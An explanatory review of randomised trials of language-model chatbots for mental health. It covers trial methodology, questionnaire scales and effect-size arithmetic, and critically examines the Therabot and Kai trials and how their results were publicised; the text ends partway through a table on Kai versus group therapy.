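# Randomised trials of language-model chatbots for health and wellbeing: what they have found so far

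## How a health chatbot is tested in a randomised trial

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in text or speech. Many people now use chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text that write their own replies. People use these chatbots for support that resembles therapy, medical questions, everyday advice and help with changing habits. The standard way to test whether they help is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers assign participants by chance to either the chatbot or a comparison, and measure the same things in both groups. Because chance alone decided who got the chatbot, the researchers can attribute a later difference between the groups to it, provided the difference is larger than chance would readily produce.

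### Scripted and generated replies

Health chatbots are older than LLMs. ELIZA, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, used a script to turn users' statements back to them, and most therapy chatbots researchers tested before 2024 also relied on replies people had written in advance. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, define a rule-based chatbot as one that follows fixed rules, decision trees or menus and cannot generate content of its own. They define an LLM chatbot as one that uses a language model both to interpret what the user writes and to produce the answer.

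Suppose a student types that she has failed an exam and says she is useless. A rule-based program matches a keyword, or sorts the message into a category such as self-criticism, and sends a reply that a person wrote in advance. An LLM writes a new reply based on the conversation so far. Its designers can steer it with instructions, extra training and filters, but nobody reads the reply before the student does.

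Many products fall between these two extremes. Im and Woo (2025), in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, describe hybrids in which machine learning helps to interpret the user's message while rules constrain the reply. A company can therefore accurately call a product "AI" even if people wrote every sentence it sends. A product's name doesn't reliably show how it works either, because the design can change while the name stays the same. According to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, the therapy app Woebot seems to have stayed scripted until it closed in 2025, whereas Wysa began with rules and now runs generative AI inside a fixed framework. An early trial of Wysa therefore tested a different system from the one people download today.

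The older trials are not enough to judge LLM chatbots, and fewer trials have tested these chatbots than the publicity suggests. Im and Woo collected 14 studies, published up to March 2025, of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. Ten were randomised trials. They enrolled between 28 and 210 people each, and several enrolled only university students. The chatbot treatment lasted one to eight weeks. Only one of the ten, a trial of a chatbot called Therabot, tested a generative model.

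It is unclear whether results from scripted chatbots would overstate or understate the benefits of LLM chatbots. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, an evaluation of one LLM chatbot, points out that scripts can feel rigid and repetitive, which may drive users away. An LLM might hold their interest better, but it may also respond inconsistently or harmfully, and it can sound like a therapist without delivering the treatment.

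### From recruitment to analysis

Researchers first decide whom to recruit. They may enrol patients with a diagnosis, people who score above a threshold on a questionnaire, or anyone who answers an advertisement. Healthy volunteers have little room to improve, and a result in students may not hold for older or sicker people. Researchers often exclude people at risk of suicide for safety reasons, so there is least evidence about the people a bad reply could harm most. Some trials of medical advice recruit people who are not ill and give each a vignette, a written medical case to treat as their own. Participants then decide what is wrong and where to seek care.

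Before enrolling anyone, the researchers should register the trial publicly and name its primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge it. A full definition states which instrument they will use, how they will summarise the results and when they will measure them, as in "the average change in a depression score eight weeks after assignment". If a trial has twenty outcomes and no primary one, researchers have many chances to find something favourable. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the handbook to the main guideline for reporting trials, cites evidence that published outcomes often differ from the registered ones, frequently in favour of statistically significant results. The guideline itself, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), lists 30 items that every trial report should contain.

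Researchers then assign participants to groups at random, usually with a computer-generated sequence. The staff who enrol participants must not be able to see or guess the next assignment. Otherwise, a recruiter who believes in the chatbot might, even unintentionally, save a place in the chatbot group for someone who looks likely to recover. Proper randomisation also tends to balance the groups on characteristics the researchers measured, such as age and severity, and on those they didn't consider.

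In a trial with a waiting-list control, the comparison group receives the chatbot only after the study ends. In a trial with an active control, the group gets something else in the meantime, such as a self-help book, writing exercises or another chatbot. In other trials, the comparison group receives usual care or, if the task is to answer a medical question, uses the sources they would normally consult.

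Participants then complete the same measurements at set times. Some people don't, and this loss, called attrition, can distort the result. If people who find a chatbot useless delete it and ignore the final questionnaire, the remaining participants will look better than the whole group. Distortion is more likely when the groups differ greatly in how many people leave or why.

The last step is the analysis, which should count every participant in their assigned group, even those who were assigned the chatbot and never opened it. This is called intention-to-treat analysis. People who keep using an app for eight weeks may be more motivated or less ill than those who stop, so comparing only them with the full control group would undo the randomisation. Where final scores are missing, researchers have to estimate them from other data or use a statistical model that allows for the gaps. Both approaches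 rest on assumptions about the people who left, so careful researchers also report analyses under less favourable assumptions. An older method, which carries each person's last known score forward to the end, has drawn severe criticism because it assumes that scores don't change after people leave, which is rarely true.

### The PHQ-9 and the GAD-7

Most mental health trials of chatbots rely on questionnaires that participants fill in themselves. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) presented one of the two most common, a depression scale with nine items, one for each symptom in the standard diagnostic criteria. Respondents mark how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. Kroenke and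 colleagues chose these widely used boundaries partly because clinicians would find them easy to remember, after checking that other cut points gave much the same results.

The GAD-7 works the same way for anxiety. Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006), in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, kept seven items, so total scores range from 0 to 21. The thresholds for mild, moderate and severe anxiety are 5, 10 and 15.

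Trials often require a score of at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 for entry. This is a good screening threshold, but it is not a diagnosis. In the original PHQ-9 research, mental health professionals interviewed 580 of the patients, and 88% of those with major depression had scored 10 or more. Of the 103 patients who scored that high, 36 had major depression, 34 had a milder depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder. Among primary care patients who scored 10 or more on the GAD-7, 29% had generalised anxiety disorder. Trials whose participants "screened positive" have therefore usually enrolled people both with and without the disorder.

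*Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) used data from 1,122 patients in two depression trials to estimate how large a change in score matters to a patient. It looked for the change at which a patient had an even chance of reporting that they felt better. On average, this was 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7, but it ranged from zero for people with very mild symptoms to 14 points on the PHQ-9 for those with the most severe. Psychological therapy services in England use stricter thresholds of 6 points on the PHQ-9 and 4 on the GAD-7.

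### An invented example

A trial might randomly assign 100 participants to a chatbot and 100 to a waiting list. Everyone would complete the PHQ-9 at the start and again after eight weeks.

| | Average at start | Average after 8 weeks | Within-group change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 14 | 9 | 5 points lower |
| Waiting list | 14 | 11 | 3 points lower |

The chatbot group improved by 5 points, from the moderate band to the mild one, while the waiting-list group improved by 3 points without a chatbot. Depression often lifts by itself, and people tend to join trials when they feel worst, so their next score is likely to be lower even without treatment. The estimated effect of the chatbot is therefore the difference between the two groups, 2 points.

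To compare trials that use different scales, researchers divide this difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The result is the effect size, written *d*. In the two trials that Bauer-Staeb and colleagues analysed, the standard deviation of the PHQ-9 at the start was between 5.6 and 5.9 points, so 5.7 is a realistic figure here:

*d* = 2 ÷ 5.7 = 0.35

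By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this one is between small and medium. Dividing the chatbot group's 5-point change by the same 5.7 would have given 0.88, a "large" effect, but more than half of it was not due to the chatbot. Reports of chatbot studies sometimes put within-group figures first, so readers have to check whether a headline number is the change within one group or the difference between groups.

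Another 200 people would have produced a slightly different result, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies from one trial to the next, is 5.7 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.81 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 2-point difference, from 0.4 to 3.6 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But it is compatible with a benefit as small as 0.4 points, which would be too small to notice, or as large as 3.6 points.

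With 25 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would run from about −1.2 to 5.2. That result would be consistent with either a useful chatbot or a slightly harmful one, so "no significant difference" would describe it poorly.

Attrition can distort a trial's result more than a small sample does. Suppose that only 70 of the 100 chatbot users answered the final questionnaire, that the average of 9 came from them alone, and that the missing 30 were still at 14. The true average for the group would be 10.5, and the benefit over the waiting list would shrink from 2 points to half a point. Recruiting more people would not fix this if 30% of them kept leaving for the same reason.

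### What the comparison group gets

The 2-point advantage in the example applies only to the comparison with a waiting list. If the comparison group had been given a good self-help book instead, the same chatbot with the same users might have shown an advantage of half a point or none.

Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, measured how much the choice of control group matters in 333 trials of psychotherapy with 41,480 participants. They reported effects as *g*, which is *d* corrected for small samples. Therapy had an average effect of 0.95 against waiting lists and 0.63 against usual care, and the gap remained after they adjusted for other differences between the trials. The main reason seems to be that people on waiting lists improved less, by 0.37 from start to end, compared with 0.64 for people in usual care.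 Some people on a waiting list may put off changing anything until their turn comes, and usual care may include real treatment. All the therapies in this analysis involved some human support, so the exact figures do not apply to a chatbot that people use alone, though there is little reason to expect the direction of the difference to change.

A waiting-list comparison also cannot separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of having something new to do each day. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a commentary on a trial by MIT and OpenAI, argues that a fairer comparison for personal conversations with a chatbot would be impersonal ones with the same chatbot. This is close to a digital sham, or digital placebo, which *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham* (Bos, Preller and colleagues, 2023) describes as a program that ideally copies the design, components and duration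 of the real one but omits its active ingredient.

People given shams also improve. *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) pooled 30 trials of digital programs and found an average improvement of 0.44 on the PHQ-9 within the sham groups. This figure includes natural recovery, so it doesn't show how much the sham itself contributed. Researchers running a study without a control group could wrongly credit that much improvement to their app. A sham chatbot is also hard to design because the active ingredient is unclear. It could be the CBT exercises or simply the experience of being answered.

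Comparing a chatbot with usual care or usual sources of information comes closest to the choice that people actually face, but both vary by place and change over time. A participant told to look up symptoms in the usual way may use a search engine that displays text from an LLM. People in any control group can also open a public chatbot on their own, and if many do, the trial will understate the difference that having a chatbot makes.

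Comparing a chatbot with a treatment already known to work is the hardest test and the easiest to misread. If a small trial finds no significant difference between a chatbot and a therapist, the chatbot may be as good, or the trial may have been too small to detect that it is worse. To claim that the two are about equal, researchers need to run a non-inferiority trial, in which they state in advance how much worse the chatbot can acceptably be and then show that the confidence interval for the difference stays within that margin.

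### Knowing who has the chatbot

In a drug trial, both groups can take identical-looking pills, so that nobody knows who has the real drug. This is called blinding. A chatbot trial that compares users with people on a waiting list cannot be blinded, because everyone knows who has the chatbot.

The choice of control group matters because participants rate their own symptoms on questionnaires such as the PHQ-9. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of InsightApp for Anxiety, Valued Action, and Psychological Resilience*, a trial of an app for emotional difficulties, lists several reasons scores can improve that have nothing to do with the method being tested. Participants who have set themselves the goal of feeling better may begin to manage their emotions for that reason alone. They may expect an app to work, and the expectation may lift their mood. They may also guess what the researchers hope to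 find and adjust their answers to match, which changes their scores but not how they feel. The first two effects can make people feel better, but any convincing app might produce them. The researchers gave the control group a matching app with attention and memory tasks instead of the coaching.

Participants who know they were given a chatbot may well rate their mood differently because of it. An interviewer who does not know the assignments can reduce this bias, but still depends on what participants say. Outcomes that do not depend on participants' judgement are safer. A vaccination register, for example, records an injection only if the person has had it.

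### Tests that came before the trials

Trials are slow and expensive, and before the first ones, most of what developers knew about health chatbots came from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or conversations used to score a model without real users. Most health benchmarks have taken one of three forms.

The simplest way to test a health chatbot is with exam questions. The model answers questions like those in medical licensing exams, often multiple-choice, and a computer checks its answers against a key. Each question already sets out the relevant facts clearly, which a worried person at home seldom does.

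Grading a model's replies is closer to testing it in ordinary use. The model answers a patient's message in free text, and clinicians score the answer for qualities such as accuracy, safety and empathy. Because clinicians' time is expensive, developers often use a second language model to score the replies against written criteria. This makes it possible to grade thousands of replies, but any errors or biases in the grading model affect the scores.

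Simulated patients extend the test to a whole conversation. A language model receives a description of a person's symptoms, history and manner of speaking, and plays that person while the chatbot under test responds. Experts or another model then judge the transcript. The evaluation of the chatbot for young people with depression used artificial users and clinical experts to check whether the program delivered behavioural activation, a treatment in which people plan and carry out rewarding activities, as therapists intend it. In psychotherapy research, experts use rating scales to check this in human therapists, but developers have seldom applied comparable scales to chatbots. Simulated patients answer every question and never close the app halfway through, so these tests cannot show whether real people would keep using the chatbot or whether their PHQ-9 depression scores would be lower after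 eight weeks.

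## Therabot: a therapy chatbot against a waiting list

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, March 2025) reported the first randomised trial of an LLM chatbot as a treatment for depression, anxiety and eating problems. Researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire gave 106 adults a smartphone app called Therabot and put 104 others on a waiting list. Four weeks later, depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group. The 3.5-point difference is the trial's estimate of Therabot's effect on depression. Dartmouth's press release led with a 51% reduction in symptoms, a figure that does not compare the two groups.

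### How Therabot produced its replies

Therabot's replies came from a language model, not from a script. The psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began work on it in 2019. According to The Star (2025), which reprinted a New York Times report, their first model produced despairing messages about its own suicidal thoughts, and their second repeatedly attributed users' problems to their parents.

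The team trained the trial version of Therabot on dialogues that team members had written, so the model did not learn from transcripts of real patients. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* describes the dialogues as simulated CBT sessions, developed by a group that included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist. Research assistants wrote them, according to *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's public registration. Development took more than 100,000 hours of human work.

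The researchers used the dialogues to fine-tune an LLM. Fine-tuning means taking a model that has already learned to write from a very large body of general text and training it further on a much smaller set of examples, so that its output resembles them. The finished model can still write something that none of the experts would have approved. Valley News (2026) reported Heinz as saying in August that the team had trained its own model from scratch. The 2025 paper describes fine-tuning and cites two openly available models, Falcon and LLaMA-2, so he may have meant a later version.

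Participants could start a conversation whenever they liked or respond to a daily notification. The model wrote each reply from a prompt, the conversation so far and the newest message. If the program detected signs of suicidal thinking, it displayed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line.

Trained staff checked Therabot's replies only after it had sent them. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial, reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Participants sent roughly 26,000 messages, so staff made about one correction for every 2,000 messages.

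That rate probably understates how often the replies fell short, since it counts only those that staff noticed and thought serious enough to correct. Jacobson has said that in evaluations of earlier versions, more than 90% of responses were consistent with good therapeutic practice. That test is stricter, and the figure allows for far more lapses. Because staff were standing by during the trial, it also provides little evidence about how safe Therabot would be without them.

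### Who took part and for how long

The team recruited adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had to score high enough on questionnaires for depression, generalised anxiety or risk of an eating disorder. They did not need a clinician's diagnosis, although Dartmouth's publicity described them as diagnosed. The researchers excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis.

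Before randomising, the researchers sorted participants by main condition, which helps keep the two groups alike. Many people had more than one condition. Of the 210 participants, 142 met the threshold for depression, 116 for anxiety and 89 for high risk of an eating disorder. About 60% had at least a bachelor's degree and 60% were women. Around 27% were already receiving other treatment, including 17 people who had both medication and psychotherapy.

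The app prompted the Therabot group every day for the first four weeks. The prompts then stopped, but people could keep using the app for the next four weeks. The waiting-list group received Therabot after week eight. Because the Therabot group still had the chatbot at week eight, the results at that point cannot show whether the benefit would last without it. Only seven of the 210 participants dropped out, very few for a trial of an app, so dropouts are unlikely to have distorted the results much.

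### Changes in symptoms

| Average change in PHQ-9 score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | −3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | −3.71 |

Nearly all of the difference appeared in the first four weeks. Between weeks four and eight, the two groups improved by similar amounts, 1.80 points in the Therabot group and 1.59 in the waiting-list group.

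Heinz and colleagues note that a fall of five points or more on the PHQ-9 is clinically meaningful, and the average Therabot user improved by more than that. But the difference between the groups was smaller than five points, and close to the 3.7 points that Bauer-Staeb and colleagues estimated would matter to the average patient. The average can also hide large benefits for some people and none for others. If about half of the 142 participants with depression were given Therabot, the 95% confidence interval for the four-week difference runs from roughly 1.5 to 5.5 points.

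The trial measured anxiety with the GAD-Q-IV, which is a different questionnaire from the GAD-7 and has no agreed threshold for a meaningful change. The published effect size was 0.84 at four weeks (confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.79 at eight weeks (0.32 to 1.26).

The researchers measured concern about weight on a scale from 0 to 100 in people at high risk of an eating disorder. The effect size was 0.82 at four weeks and 0.63 at eight weeks, with an interval of 0.07 to 1.18 for the eight-week result. The evidence is weakest for this group, which was also the smallest. Worrying less about weight may lower someone's risk, but following 89 people for eight weeks could not show whether Therabot prevented any eating disorders.

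### Use and therapeutic alliance

Mental health apps often fail to keep people using them, and Therabot did much better than most. According to a summary from Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, where the team works, 95% of the Therabot group used the app. On average they sent 260 messages and spent 6.18 hours with it on 24 days, or about 15 minutes per day of use. The number of messages ranged from 1 to 1,557. These figures must cover the whole study, rather than four weeks as some accounts state, because one person used Therabot on 60 days.

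Participants also completed the Working Alliance Inventory, a standard questionnaire on the bond and shared purpose between client and therapist. Their average score was 3.59, similar to published scores for outpatient psychotherapy. They rated Therabot 6.42 out of 7 for ease of use and 4.90 out of 7 for similarity to a real therapist.

The alliance score shows that people were willing to describe their relationship with a program in terms meant for a therapist, but not that the relationship made them better. People who were already improving may have rated Therabot more warmly, and the comparison with human therapists relies on scores from different patients in other studies. In Dartmouth's press release, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, Jacobson said the team had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". Heinz later told Valley News that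 some users seemed disappointed when the trial ended, and that the team now ends each study with a formal hand-off.

### Why the effect size can be 0.6 or 0.9

The paper gives effect sizes of 0.845 to 0.903 for depression, which are large by the usual convention. Dividing the difference between the two groups' average changes by the standard deviation of the change gives a smaller effect size. At four weeks, that standard deviation was 6.12 points in the Therabot group and 6.03 in the waiting-list group, or about 6.08 combined. At eight weeks, the combined figure was 5.96.

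*d* at four weeks = (6.13 − 2.63) ÷ 6.08 = 0.58

*d* at eight weeks = (7.93 − 4.22) ÷ 5.96 = 0.62

The result barely changes, to 0.61 and 0.65, if we instead use the spread of PHQ-9 scores at the start of a typical depression trial, which is about 5.7 points.

The published figures come from a different kind of analysis. Heinz and colleagues used a statistical model that treats questionnaire scores as ordered categories. For any given score, the model estimates the odds that a participant will be at or below it: the probability that this happens divided by the probability that it does not. It then estimates how many times higher those odds are with Therabot than without it. This is the odds ratio, and the researchers converted its natural logarithm into an effect size. The usual formula is:

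*d* = ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π = ln(odds ratio) ÷ 1.81

Worked backwards, an effect size of 0.845 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 4.6, and 0.903 to one of about 5.1.

The number 1.81 is the standard deviation of the random variation that a model of this type assumes. Because the model includes a separate term for each participant's general level of depression, this variation covers only the movement of a person's scores around their own level. A change score contains two such movements, one from the first questionnaire and one from the last, so its standard deviation is larger by a factor of about √2, or 1.41. Multiplying 0.58 and 0.62 by 1.41 gives roughly 0.8 and 0.9, close to the published values. This calculation simplifies the model, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from how variation is measured, not from a difference in how much people improved.

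Both figures are valid, but 0.6 is better for comparison with other trials, which usually divide by the spread of scores between people. By that measure, Therabot's effect on depression was larger than the average of 0.40 across ten studies in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, but smaller than the average of 0.95 for human-supported therapies against waiting lists in the analysis by Cuijpers and colleagues. The published effect sizes for anxiety and weight concerns are probably high for the same reason as those for depression.

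In the press release, Jacobson called the trial's results comparable to those of people with access to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". Slashdot's *First Trial of Generative AI Therapy Shows It Might Help With Depression* (2025), which repeats an MIT Technology Review report, likened them to what trials find after 16 hours of treatment by a person. These comparisons would look reasonable with an effect size near 0.9, but they look generous with one of 0.6. Heinz and colleagues did not assign anyone to a human therapist, so the comparisons depend entirely on other trials with other participants.

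### The 51% reduction and the 106 participants

Dartmouth's press release reported average reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about body image and weight. All three are changes within the Therabot group.

According to a graphic in the press release, the 51% reduction was measured at eight weeks. The paper reports that the Therabot group's average PHQ-9 score had fallen by 7.93 points by then. If that was 51% of the starting score, the group began at about 15.5, just inside the moderately severe band. If the waiting-list group started at the same level, its fall of 4.22 points would be a 27% reduction without any chatbot. That would leave about 24 percentage points to credit to Therabot, slightly less than half of the headline figure.

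The press release mentions the control group with the result for weight concerns, but not with the other two results. It also says that all participants using Therabot experienced a marked reduction in symptoms, but an average reduction can't show that every participant improved markedly.

The same document is probably the source of a common error about the trial's size. It says that the trial "consisted of 106 people" and mentions the control group of 104 only much further down. The Brighter Side of News' *World's first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide 'gold-standard' care* later reported that researchers had divided 106 participants between Therabot and a control group, which would make the trial about half its real size. Dartmouth's later announcement, *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), gave the correct total of 210 but repeated the three percentages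 without giving the control group's results.

### Objections and the researchers' replies

Critics have mostly objected to the waiting list. Torous and Cipriani (2025) argued in *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* that almost anything does better than a waiting list, and that a trial of this kind can establish feasibility but not efficacy. They also cited the editor of the journal that published the trial, who had compared the trial's importance to that of GPT-1, OpenAI's early model from 2018, rather than GPT-4. The psychologist Linda Michaels, who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, made a similar point in *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a letter to the editor published by MindSite News. She wrote that talking about problems usually helps, even if it is only to a pet or in a diary.

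Because the researchers assigned people at random, the trial supports the conclusion that getting Therabot, rather than waiting for it, lowered the symptoms people reported. Torous and Cipriani therefore slightly overstate their case. However, the trial can't establish whether the CBT techniques were responsible.

The waiting-list group did not do unusually badly either, so it is hard to argue that Therabot looked good only because people did not improve while they waited. Cuijpers and colleagues found an average improvement of 0.37 on waiting lists in psychotherapy trials. The improvement in Dartmouth's waiting-list group, divided by 5.7 points, was 0.46 after four weeks and 0.74 after eight.

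The researchers tried to give both groups similar amounts of contact with the study team. In its own summary, the Dartmouth centre calls for trials with an active control and a comparison with in-person therapy of the same length, so the two sides largely agree on what should come next. A later trial of another chatbot, Kai, included a group-therapy arm.

The trial recruited through online advertisements, and people who volunteer for an AI therapy study this way are likely to be comfortable with the technology and may expect it to work. Heinz and colleagues acknowledged that their sample might lean towards younger, technically minded people who were open to AI. The Mental Elf thought the researchers passed over this too quickly and said too little about education and income. Participants' enthusiasm could also widen the difference between the groups, if those who got the app expected to improve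 and those who had to wait were disappointed.

Participants also rated their own symptoms, and no independent interviewer checked their scores. The registration describes the trial as "single blind", but participants plainly knew whether they had the app. The account on Slashdot describes self-report as imperfect but still one of the best tools available, which is fair for moods that only the person can feel. Michaels objected to symptom scores more broadly, because people also go to therapy to understand themselves and improve their relationships, and the trial's main outcomes did not cover either.

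Michaels also complained that Therabot's developers had tested their own product. Their financial interest has since become clearer. Jacobson and Heinz co-founded a company, Therabot Labs, and Dartmouth News' *Brian Pogue and Nick Jacobson to Receive Innovation Awards* (2026) credits Jacobson with working to license the technology and secure funding. Developers often run the first trial of a treatment, and Therabot's registered theirs publicly and used standard questionnaires, which limits how much they could bias the result. Jacobson has generally answered doubts about AI therapy by saying that his team took the time to run a randomised trial while others rushed products out. That is a good reason to take Therabot more seriously than an untested app, but only a trial run by people with no stake in it would answer Michaels' objection.

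Heinz and Jacobson have been more cautious about safety than about efficacy. When the results came out, Heinz said no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. In Geisel School of Medicine's *Are A.I. Therapy Chatbots Safe to Use?*, Jacobson later called the evidence for Therabot's effectiveness "strong" and said the focus had moved to releasing it carefully. The evidence is promising, but it is an overstatement to call it strong on the basis of one trial against a waiting list, with an effect size of about 0.6.

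### Therabot studies since 2025

In July 2026, Dartmouth said that Therabot was in beta testing and that several trials in different clinical settings were finishing or about to begin, but it gave no results from them. In August, Valley News reported that Therabot was still available only in approved research studies, and that Heinz could not say when or whether it would reach the market. The Dartmouth results do not apply to two unrelated products that are also called Therabot, one of which runs on GPT-4.

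Heinz also told the newspaper that he doubts the US Food and Drug Administration will ever approve Therabot, because the agency is used to products that stay fixed and Therabot is built to keep changing. The 2025 results come from the model participants used then, so each substantial change makes them a less certain guide to the current one.

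## Kai: a chatbot against group therapy and a waiting list

The Therabot trial did not show how a chatbot compares with treatment by a person. In April 2026, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues reported a trial that made this comparison, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*. They assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai (336 students), face-to-face group therapy (331) or a waiting list (328), and questioned them again three months later. At the end of the 12 weeks, Kai users were less anxious than students in either of the other groups, but group therapy did no better than the waiting list for anxiety.

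In July, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) published further results under the same registration number, in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*. They report that 977 students were randomised, 18 fewer than in the first paper, and do not explain the difference. The difference probably matters little, because the results in the two papers are nearly identical. The average scores given here for each group come from the 977 students.

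### How Kai produced its replies

Kai combines a language model with prepared material. It runs inside WhatsApp or iMessage and has separate components for detecting emotion, working out what the user wants, generating open dialogue and running structured conversations. Its developers steer the replies with fine-tuning, prompts and retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program finds relevant material in a library of therapeutic exercises and adds it to the model's input. These are standard ways of controlling an LLM, so a model evidently wrote the open dialogue. The second paper does not name the model or report the share of messages it wrote.

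Besides talking with students, Kai assessed them at the start and drew up a personal plan, then sent morning and evening prompts, breathing exercises, videos, reminders and weekly progress summaries. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Anat Shoshani, who led the trial, as saying that conversation was "only one layer" of the product.

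Kai screened messages for signs of suicidal thinking or severe hopelessness and sent crisis-line details when it found them. Licensed clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations and could contact the student directly. The clinicians were on call at all hours, according to *Therapy at your fingertips*, a Reichman University press release.

The trial therefore measured the effect of a staffed service, so it can't show what the chatbot would have done alone. The clinicians probably contributed little to the average improvement, since they dealt only with flagged conversations and the trial excluded students who were acutely suicidal. They matter more to the safety results. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports no serious adverse events, and brief increases in distress in four Kai users and five students in group therapy. These results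 are reassuring about Kai when clinicians monitor it, but they are little guide to how it would handle a crisis without them. To isolate the effect of the conversation, researchers would need another group that received the same exercises, reminders and monitoring without the dialogue.

### Kai against the waiting list

The students were aged 18 to 35 and had scored at least 3 on either the anxiety or the depression half of the PHQ-4, a four-question screening test. None was in psychotherapy or taking psychiatric medication. Most had mild symptoms, with average starting scores of 7.9 on the PHQ-9 and 7.4 on the GAD-7. They received course credit for taking part.

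The table shows how much better or worse Kai users did than people on the waiting list, with 95% confidence intervals. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms in the Kai group. For wellbeing and life satisfaction, positive numbers mean the Kai group did better.

| Kai minus waiting list | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −2.15 (−2.65 to −1.65) | −2.08 (−2.85 to −1.30) |
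| Depression (PHQ-9) | −1.99 (−2.63 to −1.35) | −1.79 (−2.82 to −0.76) |
| Wellbeing (WHO-5, 0 to 100) | 9.16 (6.14 to 12.18) | 10.13 (7.11 to 13.15) |
| Life satisfaction | 2.58 (1.62 to 3.54) | 2.79 (1.67 to 3.91) |
| Post-traumatic stress | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Dividing the 12-week differences by the spread of scores at the start gives effect sizes of about 0.44 for anxiety, 0.39 for depression and 0.64 for wellbeing. By the same method, Therabot's effect on depression was about 0.6.

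More than half of the difference in anxiety between the groups arose because students on the waiting list got worse. Kai users' average score fell from 7.22 to 6.31, while the waiting-list average rose from 7.50 to 8.66. Depression scores fell by 0.92 points among Kai users and rose by 0.99 among students on the waiting list. Untreated people in trials usually improve a little, but this trial took place during what Shoshani called a prolonged period of national stress. Kai may have done more to protect students from strain than to relieve symptoms they already had. In a calmer year, students on the waiting list might have improved without treatment, and the gap could have been smaller.

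A difference of this size may be too small for students to notice. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, doubted that the numerical improvement meant people felt less depressed or anxious (Washington Times, 2026). The whole confidence interval for anxiety falls short of Bauer-Staeb and colleagues' 3.3-point threshold for the average patient, but most of these students had mild symptoms, for which smaller changes can matter.

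The results look much more impressive for students who started with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more. HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that 57.9% of those given Kai had dropped below 10 after 12 weeks, compared with 9.8% on the waiting list. This count treats a fall from 10 to 9 the same as a fall from 20 to 5, so it can't show how much better people felt. For depression, the second paper gives 46.5% and 14.1% after 12 weeks. Three months later the figures were 50.9% and 37.3%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

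Post-traumatic stress scores fell slightly in all three groups. Shoshani has said that trauma may need specialised treatment and human care. That is reasonable, but the trial is weak evidence for it. Only about 13% of the students started above the threshold on the four-question trauma scale, so most had little room to improve. The human-led groups did not reduce these symptoms relative to the waiting list either.

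### Kai against group therapy

| Kai minus group therapy | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −2.17 (−2.67 to −1.67) | −1.65 (−2.42 to −0.87) |
| Wellbeing (WHO-5, 0 to 100) | 5.72 (2.71 to 8.73) | 6.08 (3.07 to 9.10) |
| Life satisfaction | 1.19 (0.23 to 2.14) | 2.17 (1.05 to 3.29) |
| Post-traumatic stress | No significant difference | No significant difference |

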